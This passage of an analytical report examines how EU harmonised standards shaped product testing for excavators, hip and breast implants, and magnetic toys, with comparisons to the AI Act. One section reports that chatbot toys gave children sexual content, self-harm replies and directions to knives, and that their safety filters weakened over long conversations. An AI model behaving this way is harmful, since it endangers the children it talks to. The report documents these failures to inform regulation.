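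However, the absence of enforcement is weak evidence that machines are safe, because authorities inspect few of them. In the 2018 evaluation, around three-quarters of the businesses consulted had not had a machinery inspection in the previous five years. About half said no authority had ever inspected any of their relevant products.

The claim that authorities had not challenged the standard is also too strong. Thierbach reports that their coordination group asked CEN and ISO in early 2014 to revise the visibility test as soon as possible, although the authorities may not have started the formal procedure for challenging the standard.

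Cameras were also in dispute. KAN argued that technically mature cameras were available and usually gave a better view than mirrors. It wanted manufacturers to prefer cameras wherever the driver had no direct view, and the standards to reflect this. But according to KHL's *Earthmoving machine uncertainty* (2015), the German manufacturers' association VDMA regarded the cameras on the market as comfort or assistance systems, which could not replace good organisation on the building site.

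Both arguments have some merit. A site still needs to keep people away from moving machines, because a camera does not help a driver who isn't looking at the screen. But that is a poor reason to leave cameras out of a visibility standard. The Health and Safety Executive reported that one of the Commission's reasons for the restriction was that ISO 5006 did not fully reflect what modern visibility aids could do.

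### Eight and a half years to restore the full presumption

The authorities' coordination group recommended five changes to the test:

- Makers should give the driver a direct view where possible.
- The test object should be 1 metre tall where necessary, rather than 1.5 metres.
- Screens and mirrors for reversing should be in front of the driver.
- Moving parts, such as an excavator's arm, should not block these aids.
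- A driver should never have to look in one mirror to see another.

ISO published a new edition of the test in April 2017, and CECE's *Operators field of view* states that this edition met all five recommendations. But it was still a static test using a rectangle and a 12-metre circle, according to its published scope (ISO, 2017). In November 2016, BG BAU, the German accident insurer for the building trade, had objected that the revision took too little account of machines moving while they work, as opposed to reversing. CECE replied that this was a completely new topic, which the authorities had not included in their recommendations, and that ISO would consider it in a later, fuller revision.

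CEN then updated EN 474-1 in 2018, and in March 2019 the Commission restored the presumption on visibility for most earth-moving machines but kept the restriction for hydraulic excavators. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2021/1813* (2021) attributes the remaining problem to the combination of this general standard with EN 474-5, the separate standard for excavators. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2022/621* (2022) explains that the two standards together did not ensure that the driver could operate the machine and its tools safely in foreseeable conditions.

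BG BAU's objection suggests a likely reason. An excavator's cab and arm turn while it digs, so the areas the driver needs to see keep changing. A test designed for reversing could miss this.

The next version, from 2019, kept the same visibility problem and acquired a second restriction. It concerned quick couplers, the devices that attach tools such as buckets, because the standard did not require an active warning if the operator attached a tool incorrectly. The history of the visibility clause looks like this:

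| From | Version of EN 474-1 | Does following the visibility clause give the presumption? |
|---|---|---|
| November 2013 | 2013 amendment | Yes |
| January 2015 | 2013 amendment | No |
| March 2019 | 2018 amendment | Yes, except for hydraulic excavators |
| October 2021 | 2019 amendment | Yes, except for hydraulic excavators |
| August 2023 | 2022 edition, with a new EN 474-5 | Yes, including hydraulic excavators |

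The gap closed on 2 August 2023, when the Commission cited the 2022 editions without restriction. CEA's *The harmonised standard list for the EU Machinery Directive is updated*, a notice from Kent's trade body, confirms that this also ended the restriction on quick couplers. CEN put a draft amendment to the standard out for comment in 2025, according to a listing by the German standards body DIN (2025).

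Makers could sell excavators throughout this period if they proved by their own means that visibility was adequate. The restriction did not apply to machines already sold. CECE told owners they needed to modify older machines only if a risk assessment of the particular site showed a need, so many machines designed around the old test probably stayed in use.

The correction eventually produced a stricter test for the whole industry. Thierbach thought the dispute over the presumption had sped up work on the standards, and manufacturers that had relied on the old minimum had to do more. The new test may still not be the best possible. The Health and Safety Executive has since described another method, which maps the zones the driver needs to see according to risk, and considers it more risk-based than ISO 5006.

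The Commission has also caught a faulty clause when citing a standard. In the same 2023 decision that closed the excavator gap, it restricted a standard for forestry machines that allowed the first step on some machines to be as high as 700 mm, instead of 550 mm. Officials concluded that this could cause slips and falls. A step height is easy to check against an accepted limit, but a weakness in a visibility test may become apparent only after accidents.

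### Why accident figures cannot settle the question

The Commission's 2018 evaluation is the broadest attempt to find out whether the Machinery Directive made machines safer. Much of its research came from *Evaluation of Directive 2006/42/EC on Machinery* (Simmonds, Brown and Rentel, 2017), a study written for the consultancy Technopolis. The study used official statistics and documents, a public survey of 342 respondents, 98 responses to more detailed questionnaires and 44 interviews. Commission staff added their own work on digital technology.

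About 83% of respondents said that protection for users of machinery had increased over the previous ten years, and around 70% thought that accidents had become fewer and less severe. Nearly three-quarters said that the directive had largely or entirely achieved its safety objective. Respondents also rated the standards, with 83% calling them good or very good at keeping up with technology, but they were less satisfied with the standards available for new kinds of product.

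These answers are hard to interpret. Respondents chose to take part, so they do not represent everyone affected. About 61% were companies or industry associations, and the European Commission warned that businesses tend to favour existing rules because changes cost money. The answers were also mixed. While 45% of respondents thought the number of unsafe or non-compliant machines had fallen, 36% thought it had risen.

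The accident statistics look more objective, but they don't isolate the effect of safer machines. Accidents among plant and machine operators and assemblers fell by 46% between 2008 and 2013. Those years included a deep recession, and accidents fall when fewer people are at work, even if the machines are no safer. Employers may also have trained workers better, automated dangerous jobs or reorganised their sites.

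The available data cannot separate these causes. Public sources recorded the type of injury, the industry and the worker's occupation, but not the kind of machine involved or whether it was at fault. An accident in which an excavator reversed into a worker because of a blind spot might look the same in the figures as one in which the driver had a clear view and ignored it. The European Commission concluded that it could not establish a clear link between the directive and the fall in accidents.

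Isolating the effect of the standards would be even harder. The directive had existed in broadly the same form for almost thirty years and applied across the EU, so there was no obvious group of similar countries without it to compare. Makers also followed the standards alongside the essential requirements and national workplace rules. The machines in use in any year would have included models built to different editions of the same standard.

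A more convincing study would follow one type of machine before and after its standard changed, and compare it with a similar type whose standard stayed the same. The excavator case might have allowed such a comparison, because other earth-moving machines regained the presumption four years earlier, but researchers would have needed to know which machine was involved in each accident and what the driver could see. The new Machinery Regulation may eventually improve the data, because it provides for member states to collect information on accidents caused by machinery, using a common template from the Commission.

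## What did harmonised standards do to the testing of medical devices?

Makers of medical devices gain less from following a standard than makers of machinery do. A notified body must generally assess all but the lowest-risk devices, whatever standards the maker applies, and the maker must also show how the device performs in patients. Standards probably made testing for familiar hazards, such as electric shock and toxic materials, more thorough. But two of the sector's worst scandals, over metal hip implants and silicone breast implants, showed the limits of a standard test and of audits that focus on a company's procedures.

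### Why the presumption carries less weight

The main law is the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), usually called the Medical Device Regulation. It replaced two older directives in May 2021 and sorts devices into Classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest to highest risk. The maker of a simple Class I device, such as a wheelchair, can assess its own product. In the higher classes, a notified body usually audits the maker's quality management system and examines technical documentation. It examines the documentation for every Class III device, such as a hip implant, but for many Class IIa and IIb devices it examines only a sample.

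A maker of hip implants cannot avoid the notified body by applying harmonised standards, as a saw-maker can, but applying them leaves it less to prove. Under the regulation, the notified body must assume that a quality system built to a cited harmonised standard meets the requirements that standard covers, unless it can justify a different conclusion.

The implant maker also needs clinical evidence, which normally includes a study of the device in patients, called a clinical investigation. A cited standard, EN ISO 14155, covers how to run such a study. Following it makes the results more trustworthy, but the maker still has to find out how many patients need a second operation and whether the benefits justify the risks.

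RAPS's *European Commission expands list of well-established technologies under MDR* reports that the Commission has exempted more types of device from clinical investigations, including some implants and Class III devices. Laboratory tests and existing data matter more for those devices. They also mattered more under the old directives, which were in force during both scandals. Those directives often let a maker rely on published results for a similar device.

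### A wear test for well-placed hips

A hip replacement has a ball that turns inside a cup fixed to the pelvis. DePuy, a Johnson & Johnson company, began selling an implant called the ASR in 2003. Its ball and cup were both made of a cobalt-chromium alloy. Surgeons hoped that metal would wear more slowly than the usual plastic cup and so last longer in younger, more active patients.

Laboratories measure this wear with a hip simulator. Under the international standard ISO 14242-1, the machine moves the joint as if the patient were walking, and the load rises and falls with each step. The joint sits in diluted calf serum, which replaces the body's lubricant. The test runs for five million cycles, and technicians stop it at intervals to measure how much material has worn away. Engineers usually count a million cycles as about a year of walking, so the test represents roughly five years of use.

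The simulator keeps the ball centred in a cup mounted at one favourable angle. Surgeons cannot always achieve this alignment, and sometimes fix the cup too steeply. The load then falls on the rim of the cup (edge loading). The area of contact shrinks, the film of fluid between the surfaces breaks down, and the metal wears much faster. The debris can damage the muscle and bone around the joint. The ASR was especially vulnerable because its cup was shallower than those of many competitors, so the load reached the rim at angles that other designs tolerated.

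The problem showed up in joint registries, which record the implants patients receive and any later operations to replace them. DePuy recalled the ASR in August 2010, after data from the registry for England and Wales showed high replacement rates. Within five years, surgeons had replaced about 12% of the implants that cap the patient's own thigh bone and about 13% of those used in total hip replacements. At the time NICE, which advises the health service in England, expected no more than 10% of good implants to need replacing within ten years. Thousands of patients later sued DePuy.

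The simulator test was strong on one element of testing depth, the number of trials, but weak on another, realism. It ran five million cycles, all under the same favourable conditions. Doubling that number would have given a more precise estimate of wear in a well-placed hip but no information about a badly placed one.

ISO published a test for edge loading in May 2018, nearly eight years after the recall. *Implants for surgery -- Wear of total hip-joint prostheses* (2018), the fourth part of ISO 14242, sets conditions that simulate a steeply angled cup and covers dynamic separation, in which the ball briefly shifts away from the centre of the cup during a step. Laboratories use it together with one of the ordinary wear tests.

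The standards now cited for medical devices do not include any part of ISO 14242. The European Commission has cited a more general standard for hip implants, EN ISO 21535:2024, only since January 2026, through *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/193* (2026). The wear tests in ISO 14242 can therefore contribute to the presumption of conformity today only if a cited standard such as EN ISO 21535 refers to them. Their legal role when DePuy brought the ASR to market under the old directive is less clear.

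The ASR is therefore better evidence about standard test methods than about the presumption. ISO 14242 did not stop DePuy from testing steeper angles. But a widely accepted test can come to define adequate testing even without special legal status, and companies that use it may then give too little thought to conditions it doesn't cover.

### Eight visits to a dishonest manufacturer

The breast implant scandal began with fraud at Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company founded in 1991. PIP was supposed to fill its implants with medical silicone gel, but around 2000 its managers started using a much cheaper industrial gel in some of them, with no pattern to which ones, as Verbruggen and van Leeuwen explain in *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach*. They kept large purchases of industrial gel out of the company's books and falsified invoices so that PIP appeared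 to have bought the expected amount of medical gel.

PIP's notified body was the German certification company TÜV Rheinland. Between 1998 and 2008 it visited PIP eight times, always with advance notice. It never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants examined, according to the Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017*. The French authorities received information about possible problems in 2009 and uncovered the fraud in 2010. By then, hundreds of thousands of women worldwide had PIP implants. Early studies suggested that the implants ruptured and leaked gel significantly more often than others, and several health agencies advised women to have them removed.

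The old directive required a notified body to presume that a quality system met the legal requirements if it implemented the relevant harmonised standards. This presumption of conformity applied to the system's design. TÜV Rheinland also had to check periodically that PIP was applying the approved system, and no presumption covered those checks. PIP's fraud was a failure to apply the system, so the presumption was probably not the main reason the audits missed it.

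The more general problem is that an audit of a quality system gives only indirect evidence about the product. An auditor can confirm that a company has a rule on buying medical-grade gel, that staff know the rule, and that the records match it. This is useful in an honest company, where most defects come from carelessness or confusion and good procedures catch many of them. But the auditor learns what is in the implant only from records that the company produces, and a dishonest company can falsify them.

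Even an honest company with an excellent quality system can make a mediocre product. It might specify a shell that is too thin and then make every shell to exactly that thickness. The quality system would ensure that the shells matched the specification, but a separate product standard or clinical study would have to show whether the specification was good enough.

EN 18286, the AI Act's quality system standard, has the same limits. An auditor could check that a provider planned its tests, ran them and recorded a pass. But the auditor could not tell from the records alone whether the provider tested the version it sells or whether the tests were hard enough.

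### What the Court required of notified bodies

Elisabeth Schmitt, who received PIP implants in Germany in December 2008, had them removed in 2012. PIP was insolvent, so she sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000, arguing that it would have discovered the fraud if it had checked the delivery notes and invoices. Two German courts rejected her claim. The appeal court considered regular, announced visits enough when there was no reason to suspect improper production. Germany's highest civil court then asked the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, what the directive required of notified bodies.

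The Court of Justice held in February 2017 that the directive did not impose a general obligation on notified bodies to make unannounced visits, examine devices or inspect business records. The directive allowed them to do some of these things and left them some discretion over when. But the Court said they had "a duty to be alert". They had to act with due diligence and, if there was evidence that a device might not comply, take all the steps necessary to meet their obligations, such as deciding whether the certificate could stand.

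The judgment also recognised that the directive aimed to protect patients, which matters for whether they can claim compensation from a notified body.

A notified body's duty to be alert is useful once someone has reported a problem, but less useful for finding one that is well hidden. A body that only makes announced visits and reads the documents it is shown may never see the evidence that would trigger the duty.

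The checks Schmitt wanted might not have worked. PIP had falsified invoices to deceive anyone who compared its purchases with its production, although an auditor who contacted the gel supplier directly might have noticed a mismatch. Chemical tests on finished implants would have been harder to evade if the auditor chose the implants and tested enough of them. If half of the implants contained industrial gel, testing one at random would have had a 50% chance of catching the fraud, and testing five would have had about a 97% chance.

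The EU has since made such checks compulsory. Under its 2017 regulation, a notified body must visit the maker unannounced at least once every five years, whether or not it suspects a problem, and must normally test a sample of devices or of items from the production process. The notified body checks that the product matches its approved documentation, a comparison that nobody made at PIP.

The frequency of these visits may change. The Commission proposed a reform of the device rules in December 2025, and a committee of the European Parliament has largely supported it, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. *Proposal for risk adaptive surveillance system* (2026), by Team-NB, an association of notified bodies, proposes basing the frequency of both ordinary and unannounced audits on risk. This could direct more attention to the makers most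 likely to cause harm. But PIP looked compliant on paper for about a decade, so a risk rating based mainly on a company's audit history might have given it fewer visits.

### Where the risk standard asked less than the law

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, is a process standard like EN 18286. A maker following it identifies hazards, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, reduces the risks it considers unacceptable, and keeps reviewing the device's risks after it goes on sale.

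In 2012 CEN adopted the 2007 text of ISO 14971 unchanged as a European standard. But according to the European standard's annexes, manufacturers should not rely on that text alone. The annex for the general device directive in CEN's *Medical devices* (2012) lists seven points where the text departed from the law or could be read as doing so.

One difference between ISO 14971 and the directive was their treatment of negligible risks. The standard allowed a maker to disregard them, while the directive required the maker to reduce every risk as much as possible, however small, and to weigh all the risks together against the device's benefit. Suppose the casing of an infusion pump, which delivers medicine into a vein, has an edge that occasionally scratches a nurse's hand. The maker could dismiss the scratch as trivial under the standard, but the directive required it to consider a smoother edge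 and count any remaining risk in the overall balance.

The standard and the directive also differed on cost. ISO 14971 included reducing risks to a level "as low as reasonably practicable", which let a maker consider whether a safety measure was worth the money. The directive required makers to reduce risks "as far as possible", and CEN's annex concludes that this ruled out economic considerations. If a second sensor would make the pump's alarm more reliable, the maker could not leave it out simply because it was expensive.

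Notified bodies found a strict reading of this rule unworkable. The Notified Bodies Recommendation Group (2017) asked at what point a maker could stop reducing risk and start selling its device, and warned that patients might lose access to safe and affordable devices. The objection is reasonable, because a maker could nearly always reduce some risk a little further by spending more.

The 2017 regulation partly answers the question of how far a maker must reduce risk. It defines reducing risk "as far as possible" as going as far as the maker can without worsening the balance between benefit and risk. A maker could therefore leave out a second sensor if it would make a pump too heavy for patients to carry. The definition does not mention cost, so it gives less help to a maker whose only objection to the sensor is its price.

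Before the petitions over excavators, machines that passed the standard's visibility test were presumed to comply with the law, although the test was too weak. With ISO 14971, manufacturers could find the standard's weaknesses in its annex, but a company that worked only from the main text could follow every clause and still break the law. The public draft of EN 18286 has a similar but much shorter warning in its condition on risk management.

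ISO 14971 gave makers a much fuller risk management procedure than the older directives did, though it was more lenient about which risks they could accept. BSI's *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971* says the directives' own rules covered only risk analysis, and only in general terms. It would therefore be wrong to conclude from the standard's leniency that it lowered the level of safety. CEN's annex also reports that, in the authorities' experience, using the standard led to better compliance with the law, and that they strongly recommended it. The annex gives no figures to support this.

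### Did standards make testing more thorough?

The standards on electrical safety and biocompatibility (how the body reacts to a device's materials) are probably the best examples of standards that made testing more thorough. In both areas, committees turned a broad legal goal into specific tests that a manufacturer might not have thought of.

The general standard for electrical medical equipment, EN 60601-1, requires tests both in normal operation and with a single fault. For example, a laboratory disconnects the protective earth wire and measures how much current could leak through the patient. For a part designed for direct contact with the heart, the basic limit is 10 microamperes in normal operation and 50 with a fault. A maker that only checked whether its heart monitor worked would not detect this hazard. The standard therefore widens the range of conditions the maker tests and sets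 a limit for passing.

The biocompatibility series, EN ISO 10993, divides a similarly broad goal into separate hazards. The subjects of the parts cited in the Official Journal include damage to cells, skin irritation, allergic sensitisation, effects on blood and the breakdown of materials over time. Other parts explain how to identify the chemicals in a device and assess their toxicity. Under Part 1, the maker uses a risk management process to choose which tests each device needs, so a plaster worn for a day needs less testing than an implant.

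The methods have also changed with the science. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/1231* (2026) cited an amendment that adds more models of reconstructed human skin for irritation tests. Laboratories can use these models instead of live animals.

These examples show that the standards prescribe detailed tests, but not how much testing makers would have done without them. Large companies might have run many of the same tests anyway, because hospitals and regulators outside Europe also expect them. The standards probably had the greatest effect on small or inexperienced makers, because a list of hazards and methods saves them a lot of research.

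The tests are also useful only if the samples represent the devices that are sold. Biocompatibility tests on an implant filled with medical gel would not have shown whether the PIP implants filled with industrial gel were biocompatible. Device law therefore needs both detailed product tests and checks that the factory keeps making the product the laboratory tested.

### Uncited standards as the state of the art

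When the 2017 regulation took effect in May 2021, makers had almost no cited standards to use with it. Standards cited under the old directives did not automatically give a presumption under the new law, so CEN and CENELEC had to revise them and the Commission had to cite them again. By October 2024 the Commission had cited 26 of the 277 it had requested, or 9%, according to the European Commission's *Standardisation state of play* (2024). The pace has increased since then:

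| Date | Standards cited under the Medical Device Regulation |
|---|---|
| July 2021 | 5 |
| October 2024 | 26 |
| April 2025 | 32 |
| January 2026 | 48 |
| June 2026 | 65 |

*New harmonised standards for Medical Devices and In Vitro Diagnostics Regulations* (2026), a notice from the industry's trade association, MedTech Europe, confirms the total of 65. That is a little under a quarter of the standards requested, if the number requested has not changed. The European Commission's draft of July 2026, *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) …/… amending Implementing Decision (EU) 2021/1182* (2026), would add seven more, but there is no sign that the Commission has adopted it.

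The missing standards included some of the most important ones. The list, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2021/1182* (2021), has included the standards on quality systems and risk management since 2022. But the Commission added the general standards on electrical safety and biocompatibility, and the one on breast implants, only on 17 June 2026. German engineers had waited years for the electrical standard, EN 60601-1, in particular, according to Elektroniknet's *Gordischer Knoten gelöst?*. For the first five years of the new law, a maker that tested a heart monitor to that standard gained no presumption of conformity from it.

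Makers still had good reason to run the tests, because the regulation requires them to take account of the state of the art. BSI's *Standards and the state of the art*, drawing on official EU guidance, explains that a notified body cannot make any particular standard mandatory, but the maker must be able to show how it took the state of the art into account. The maker should therefore know and consider the latest version of a relevant standard, even if the Commission has not cited that version.

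Suppose a company applies today for approval of a new metal hip implant. ISO's edge-loading test is in an uncited standard, so passing it does not by itself give a presumption of conformity. The notified body can still ask how the implant wears when the cup is set at a steep angle, and the company will need a convincing answer. It could run the ISO test, use another method or explain why the hazard does not apply to its design. Running the published test will often be easiest, so an uncited standard can raise testing above what the cited standards require.

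This also reduces the harm from slow citation. In January 2026 the Commission cited the 2020 edition of the standard on clinical investigations, with a 2024 amendment. By July it had drafted a decision to replace that edition with a 2026 one. Under the draft, the older edition would keep its legal status for another 18 months to give makers time to adapt. If a newer edition contains an important safety test, a notified body can ask about the hazard before that period ends.

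Under this approach, a maker cannot be sure in advance which uncited standards its notified body will expect it to consider, and two notified bodies may disagree. A new edition of a standard may also require expensive tests that add little safety. The maker can argue that its own method is as good, but without a presumption of conformity it has to prove this, and a small company may find it cheaper to run the test.

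An examiner who knows the newer standards and asks about them before a product goes on sale makes a big difference. Device makers usually face one, but most providers of listed high-risk AI systems do not. If researchers publish a better test for hiring software after the Commission has cited an older one, no notified body will ask the software's providers why they have not used the better test.

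## What did harmonised standards do to the testing of toys?

Toy standards contain many physical tests that a toy either passes or fails. Most toys from ordinary shops seem to pass them. In one EU campaign, more than nine in ten magnetic toys bought in physical shops met the technical requirements. But the standard didn't include a magnet test until about three years after the first reports of children swallowing strong magnets. No cited toy standard yet covers the answers an AI chatbot inside a toy gives to a child.

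### A test with a clear pass mark

The main standards form the EN 71 series, and *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2023/740* (2023) lists the parts that give the presumption of conformity. Part 1 covers mechanical and physical hazards, Part 2 covers flammability, and Part 3 limits how much lead and other elements can leach out of a toy's material. Other parts cover narrower groups of toys, such as chemistry sets. The European Commission last changed the list in September 2026, according to EUR-Lex, the EU's online law database.

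One of the simplest tests in Part 1 uses a cylinder 31.7 mm wide, with a sloping floor that makes it between 25.4 and 57.1 mm deep. It roughly represents the throat of a child under three. To test a toy car for two-year-olds, a technician first checks whether the car fits inside without being squeezed. The technician then twists and pulls the wheels, drops the car, and puts any part that comes off into the cylinder. The car fails if it or any of these parts fits entirely inside, in any position.

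Two laboratories should nearly always get the same result, and a small firm can run the test cheaply. EN 18286, the AI Act's quality management standard, has no comparable test.

### When a maker needs an outside examiner

The European Union's *Directive 2009/48/EC* (2009), the current toy law, links the assessment procedure to the standards. A maker must first analyse the toy's hazards. If it has applied cited standards that cover all the relevant safety requirements, it assesses the toy itself. It must send the toy to a notified body for type examination in any of these cases:

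- No cited standards cover all the requirements.
- The maker has not applied the standards, or has applied only parts of them.
- The Commission has cited one of the standards with a restriction.
- The maker thinks the toy needs an outside check.

A firm that makes a plain plush bear can test it to EN 71 and declare conformity itself. If the firm adds a feature with a hazard that no cited standard covers, it has to pay a notified body and wait for a certificate, so it has a reason to drop the feature or redesign it until a cited standard covers it.

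An outside organisation, called a notified body, examines toys whose hazards no standards committee has analysed. It also reviews the maker's own hazard analysis. The AI Act has no such rule for most of its listed uses, such as hiring.

The toy rule's weakness is that it depends on the maker noticing the new hazard. A maker that misses it will conclude that EN 71 covers everything, and no outsider will check the toy before it goes on sale.

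### About three years to get a magnet test

In the early 2000s, the magnets in toys became much stronger and came loose more easily. If a child swallows two of them, they can attract each other inside the body and perforate or block the intestine. The European Commission's *Commission Decision 2008/329/EC* (2008) recorded one death in the United States and several cases of major surgery worldwide since 2006, in children aged from 10 months to 12 years. The rules on small parts did little for the older children because they mainly protect those under three.

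EN 71-1 had no requirements for magnets at the time, although CEN had already amended it 11 times. An earlier toy directive, from 1988, also required type examination when a standard did not cover all of a toy's risks, so magnetic toys should have gone to an outside examiner. The Commission gave no figure for how many did. Millions of dangerous magnetic toys reached the shops, so either makers skipped the examination or examiners approved the toys.

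| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2006 | Member states tell the Commission about accidents with magnetic building sets in the United States |
| 25 May 2007 | The Commission asks CEN for a magnet standard within 24 months |
| Summer 2007 | Companies recall over 18 million magnetic toys worldwide |
| 21 April 2008 | The Commission adopts an emergency decision requiring a warning on magnetic toys |
| 21 July 2008 | The warning becomes compulsory |
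| 1 March 2009 | CEN approves the magnet test |
| 21 April 2009 | The emergency decision expires |
| 30 April 2009 | The Commission cites the amended standard |

The emergency decision required only a label, and the European Commission called it a "partial, temporary, short-term solution". The decision expired nine days before the citation, going by the dates in EU Monitor's *Decision 2008/329* and the UK Government's *The Magnetic Toys (Safety) (Revocation) Regulations 2009* (2009).

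CEN met the deadline in the European Commission's *Standardisation Mandate to CEN to Draw Up a Standard for Magnetic Toys* (2007). It took 23 months to get from request to citation, whereas restoring the full presumption for excavators took eight and a half years. By April 2008, many toy companies had already responded to the accidents and recalls by enclosing magnets more securely. The standard therefore didn't start the improvement, but it gave every maker a definite limit to meet.

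### How the magnet limit works

Under the new clause, a loose magnet passes if it is too big to fit in the small-parts cylinder or too weak to be dangerous. The measure of weakness is the magnetic flux index, which must be below 50:

Magnetic flux index = (highest flux density in kilogauss)² × (area of the magnet's pole in mm²)

Flux density is the strength of the magnetic field. The Government of Canada's *Toys Regulations* (2011) describe how to measure the index. A technician moves a probe across the magnet's surface to find the strongest point, then calculates the area of the largest pole. For a flat disc 5 mm across, the area is π × 2.5², or about 19.6 mm². These invented examples show how the two conditions work together:

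| Magnet | Flux density | Flux index | Fits in the cylinder? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mm disc | 1.5 kG | 1.5² × 19.6 = 44 | Yes | Pass |
| 5 mm disc | 3 kG | 3² × 19.6 = 176 | Yes | Fail |
| 40 mm disc | 3 kG | 3² × 1,257 = 11,313 | No | Pass |

Doubling the flux density quadruples the index, which is why the second disc fails by a wide margin.

The test also covers magnets fixed inside a toy. The final draft, CEN's *Safety of toys* (2008), requires the laboratory to twist, pull, drop, strike and compress the toy. If a magnet is exposed but set too deep to grip, the technician also tries ten times to pull it out with another magnet or a nickel disc. Any magnet that comes loose must meet the same limit. The clause exempts magnets that only make a motor or speaker work.

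### Toys that ignore the standard

In 2022, 13 authorities from 12 European countries had 145 magnetic toys tested to EN 71-1 in a single laboratory. They bought about a third of the toys online and the rest in shops. According to the European Commission's *Toys with magnets*, 20 toys (14%) failed at least one laboratory test. The failure rate was 24% for toys bought online and 8% for those from shops. Many more, 77 toys (53%), failed the checks on warnings, markings and instructions.

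Each authority chose toys to suit its own market, not at random, so these rates may not hold for all magnetic toys, let alone all toys.

Twelve of the 15 sets of small magnetic balls sold as novelties failed the magnet clause, compared with two of the other 130 toys. Sellers often label the balls as unsuitable for children under 14 and leave off the CE marking. According to *EU Commission Publishes Note Regarding Magnetic Gadgets* (2024), a notice from the testing company SGS, the authorities agreed in 2012 that such balls are toys even if the seller intends them for adults, and the Commission repeated this in December 2023.

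The balls never met the standard, so the presumption of conformity is not to blame for these failures. A stricter limit would do little about sellers who already ignore the current one. Inspections and checks on online marketplaces would probably help more. Enforcement was slow even after the tests. The authorities judged that 12 products posed a serious risk, but by mid-April 2023 they had put only four products on Safety Gate, the EU's alert system for dangerous products, with eight more alerts pending.

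### Toys that pass and are still dangerous

The same campaign found a weakness in the magnet test itself. EN 71-1 requires the laboratory to test only one ball from a set, but the index differed considerably between balls in the same set, partly because of their paint. A set could therefore pass because the tested ball was weak, and still contain dangerous ones. The test also does not measure the combined strength of several balls that a child has joined together. The European Commission recommended that CEN's toy committee review the method.

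Wave rollers are a clearer example. A child sits low on this ride-on toy and uses both feet to drive and steer it, which leaves the hands free and close to the wheels. In January 2024, after an accident, Germany formally objected to EN 71-1, arguing that the standard did not fully cover the risk of the wheels crushing or cutting fingers.

CEN's committee replied that the toy in the accident seemed to have gaps that the existing standard already prohibited. If so, that accident happened because the maker did not follow the standard. But the committee was already drafting new requirements for crushing and shearing, and Germany pointed to similar products with risks that the standard did not cover. The European Commission agreed with Germany, concluding in *Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/1785* (2025) that wave rollers built to the relevant clauses could cause similar accidents. In September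 2025, 20 months after the objection, it removed the presumption of conformity for wave rollers under those clauses.

Makers can still sell wave rollers, but now need a type examination. The 2009 directive requires one whenever the Commission has restricted a standard that the maker uses. Read literally, that rule might cover nearly every toy, because most toys rely on EN 71-1. The new toy law avoids this by requiring an examination only if the restriction applies to the toy itself.

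There are no reliable figures on how many toys meet the standard and are still dangerous. Surveillance campaigns mostly test toys against EN 71, so they are good at finding toys that fail the standard but tend to miss hazards it doesn't cover.

### What changes in 2030

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2509* (2025) entered into force on 1 January 2026, but most of it applies only from 1 August 2030. Shops can keep selling toys that makers placed on the market before then under the old directive. Type-examination certificates issued under that directive remain valid until 1 February 2031, unless they expire sooner.

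The regulation keeps the choice between self-assessment and type examination and lets makers use common specifications in place of standards. It also adds a specific legal requirement that the size and strength of magnets must not create a risk of perforating or blocking the intestine.

Other changes deal with both kinds of dangerous toy. Each toy model will need a digital product passport, an online record of its compliance, and customs officers will check that the passport exists before they let an imported toy in. This should make it harder to sell untraceable toys, although a dishonest maker could still enter false information.

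The regulation makes clear that national authorities can act against toys that meet the specific requirements but still endanger children. The Commission can also impose measures across the EU if national authorities disagree on how to deal with the risk and no other procedure is suitable. Legislators explain in the recitals that some toys had met the specific requirements of the old directive and still put children at risk.

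### Toys with AI chatbots

In November 2026, the US PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group, published tests of seven chatbot toys. According to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026), two of them gave sexually explicit answers and told researchers where to find dangerous objects. One, a stuffed panda, listed ten places to find knives and explained how to light a match. Both toys' safety filters became less reliable as conversations went on, so a tester who asked only a few questions might have missed the problem.

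The BBC tested an AI plush toy for three-year-olds, and it answered a question about sex with a message about self-harm. Nobody could find out who made the toy, according to *AI teddy for young children gave self-harm reply, BBC finds* (Stan, 2026). *UK Government Urged to Pull AI Teddies From Shelves* (Mortimer, 2026) describes another toy that repeated a tester's request for a child to jump off a balcony. Fifty-two British MPs and peers want chatbot toys taken off the market until they are proven safe.

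These tests show that such answers are possible, but not how often children hear them. The samples were small, and adult testers may ask questions that few young children would.

The EN 71 tests can show whether a talking bear's eyes come off or its fur burns too quickly, but not whether its chatbot gives dangerous advice. The new regulation does not fill this gap, because legislators left hazards specific to AI to the AI Act. That Act's high-risk requirements probably don't apply to most chatbot toys, since conversation is not normally a safety function. A third party is more likely to assess a toy's cybersecurity, because the Cyber Resilience Act requires this for internet-connected toys that can speak or film, unless the maker has applied suitable standards, common specifications or a certification scheme.

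The new regulation still requires makers of AI toys to consider children's particular vulnerabilities in their safety assessment. A recital adds that the assessment of connected toys should cover risks to mental health where appropriate. Neither provision specifies how many conversations to test or which answers count as a failure.

It is also unclear whether a chatbot toy will need type examination. Article 26 of the European Union's regulation allows self-assessment if cited standards or common specifications cover all the relevant safety requirements that the maker has identified. If those requirements include the general duty not to endanger a child's health, a maker that recognises the risk of harmful advice will need type examination by a notified body, because no cited standard covers that risk. But a recital mentions only the particular safety requirements, and the regulation has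 none for AI. On that reading, a maker could test the toy's seams and fabric to EN 71 and sell it without any outsider having tested the chatbot.

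## Does meeting a harmonised standard protect a company from liability?

Meeting a cited harmonised standard strongly protects a company against penalties from public authorities, but a court can still order it to compensate someone its product has injured. In such a case, compliance counts as evidence of safety, and its weight depends on whether the standard dealt with the hazard that caused the injury. The prospect of paying compensation is one of the main financial reasons for a company to test more than a standard requires.

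Suppose the bench saw's guard matches the standard exactly but jams on thin strips of wood, and a customer takes it off and loses a finger. The firm could face several kinds of legal action:

| Legal action | What the other side has to prove | Effect of meeting the cited standard |
|---|---|---|
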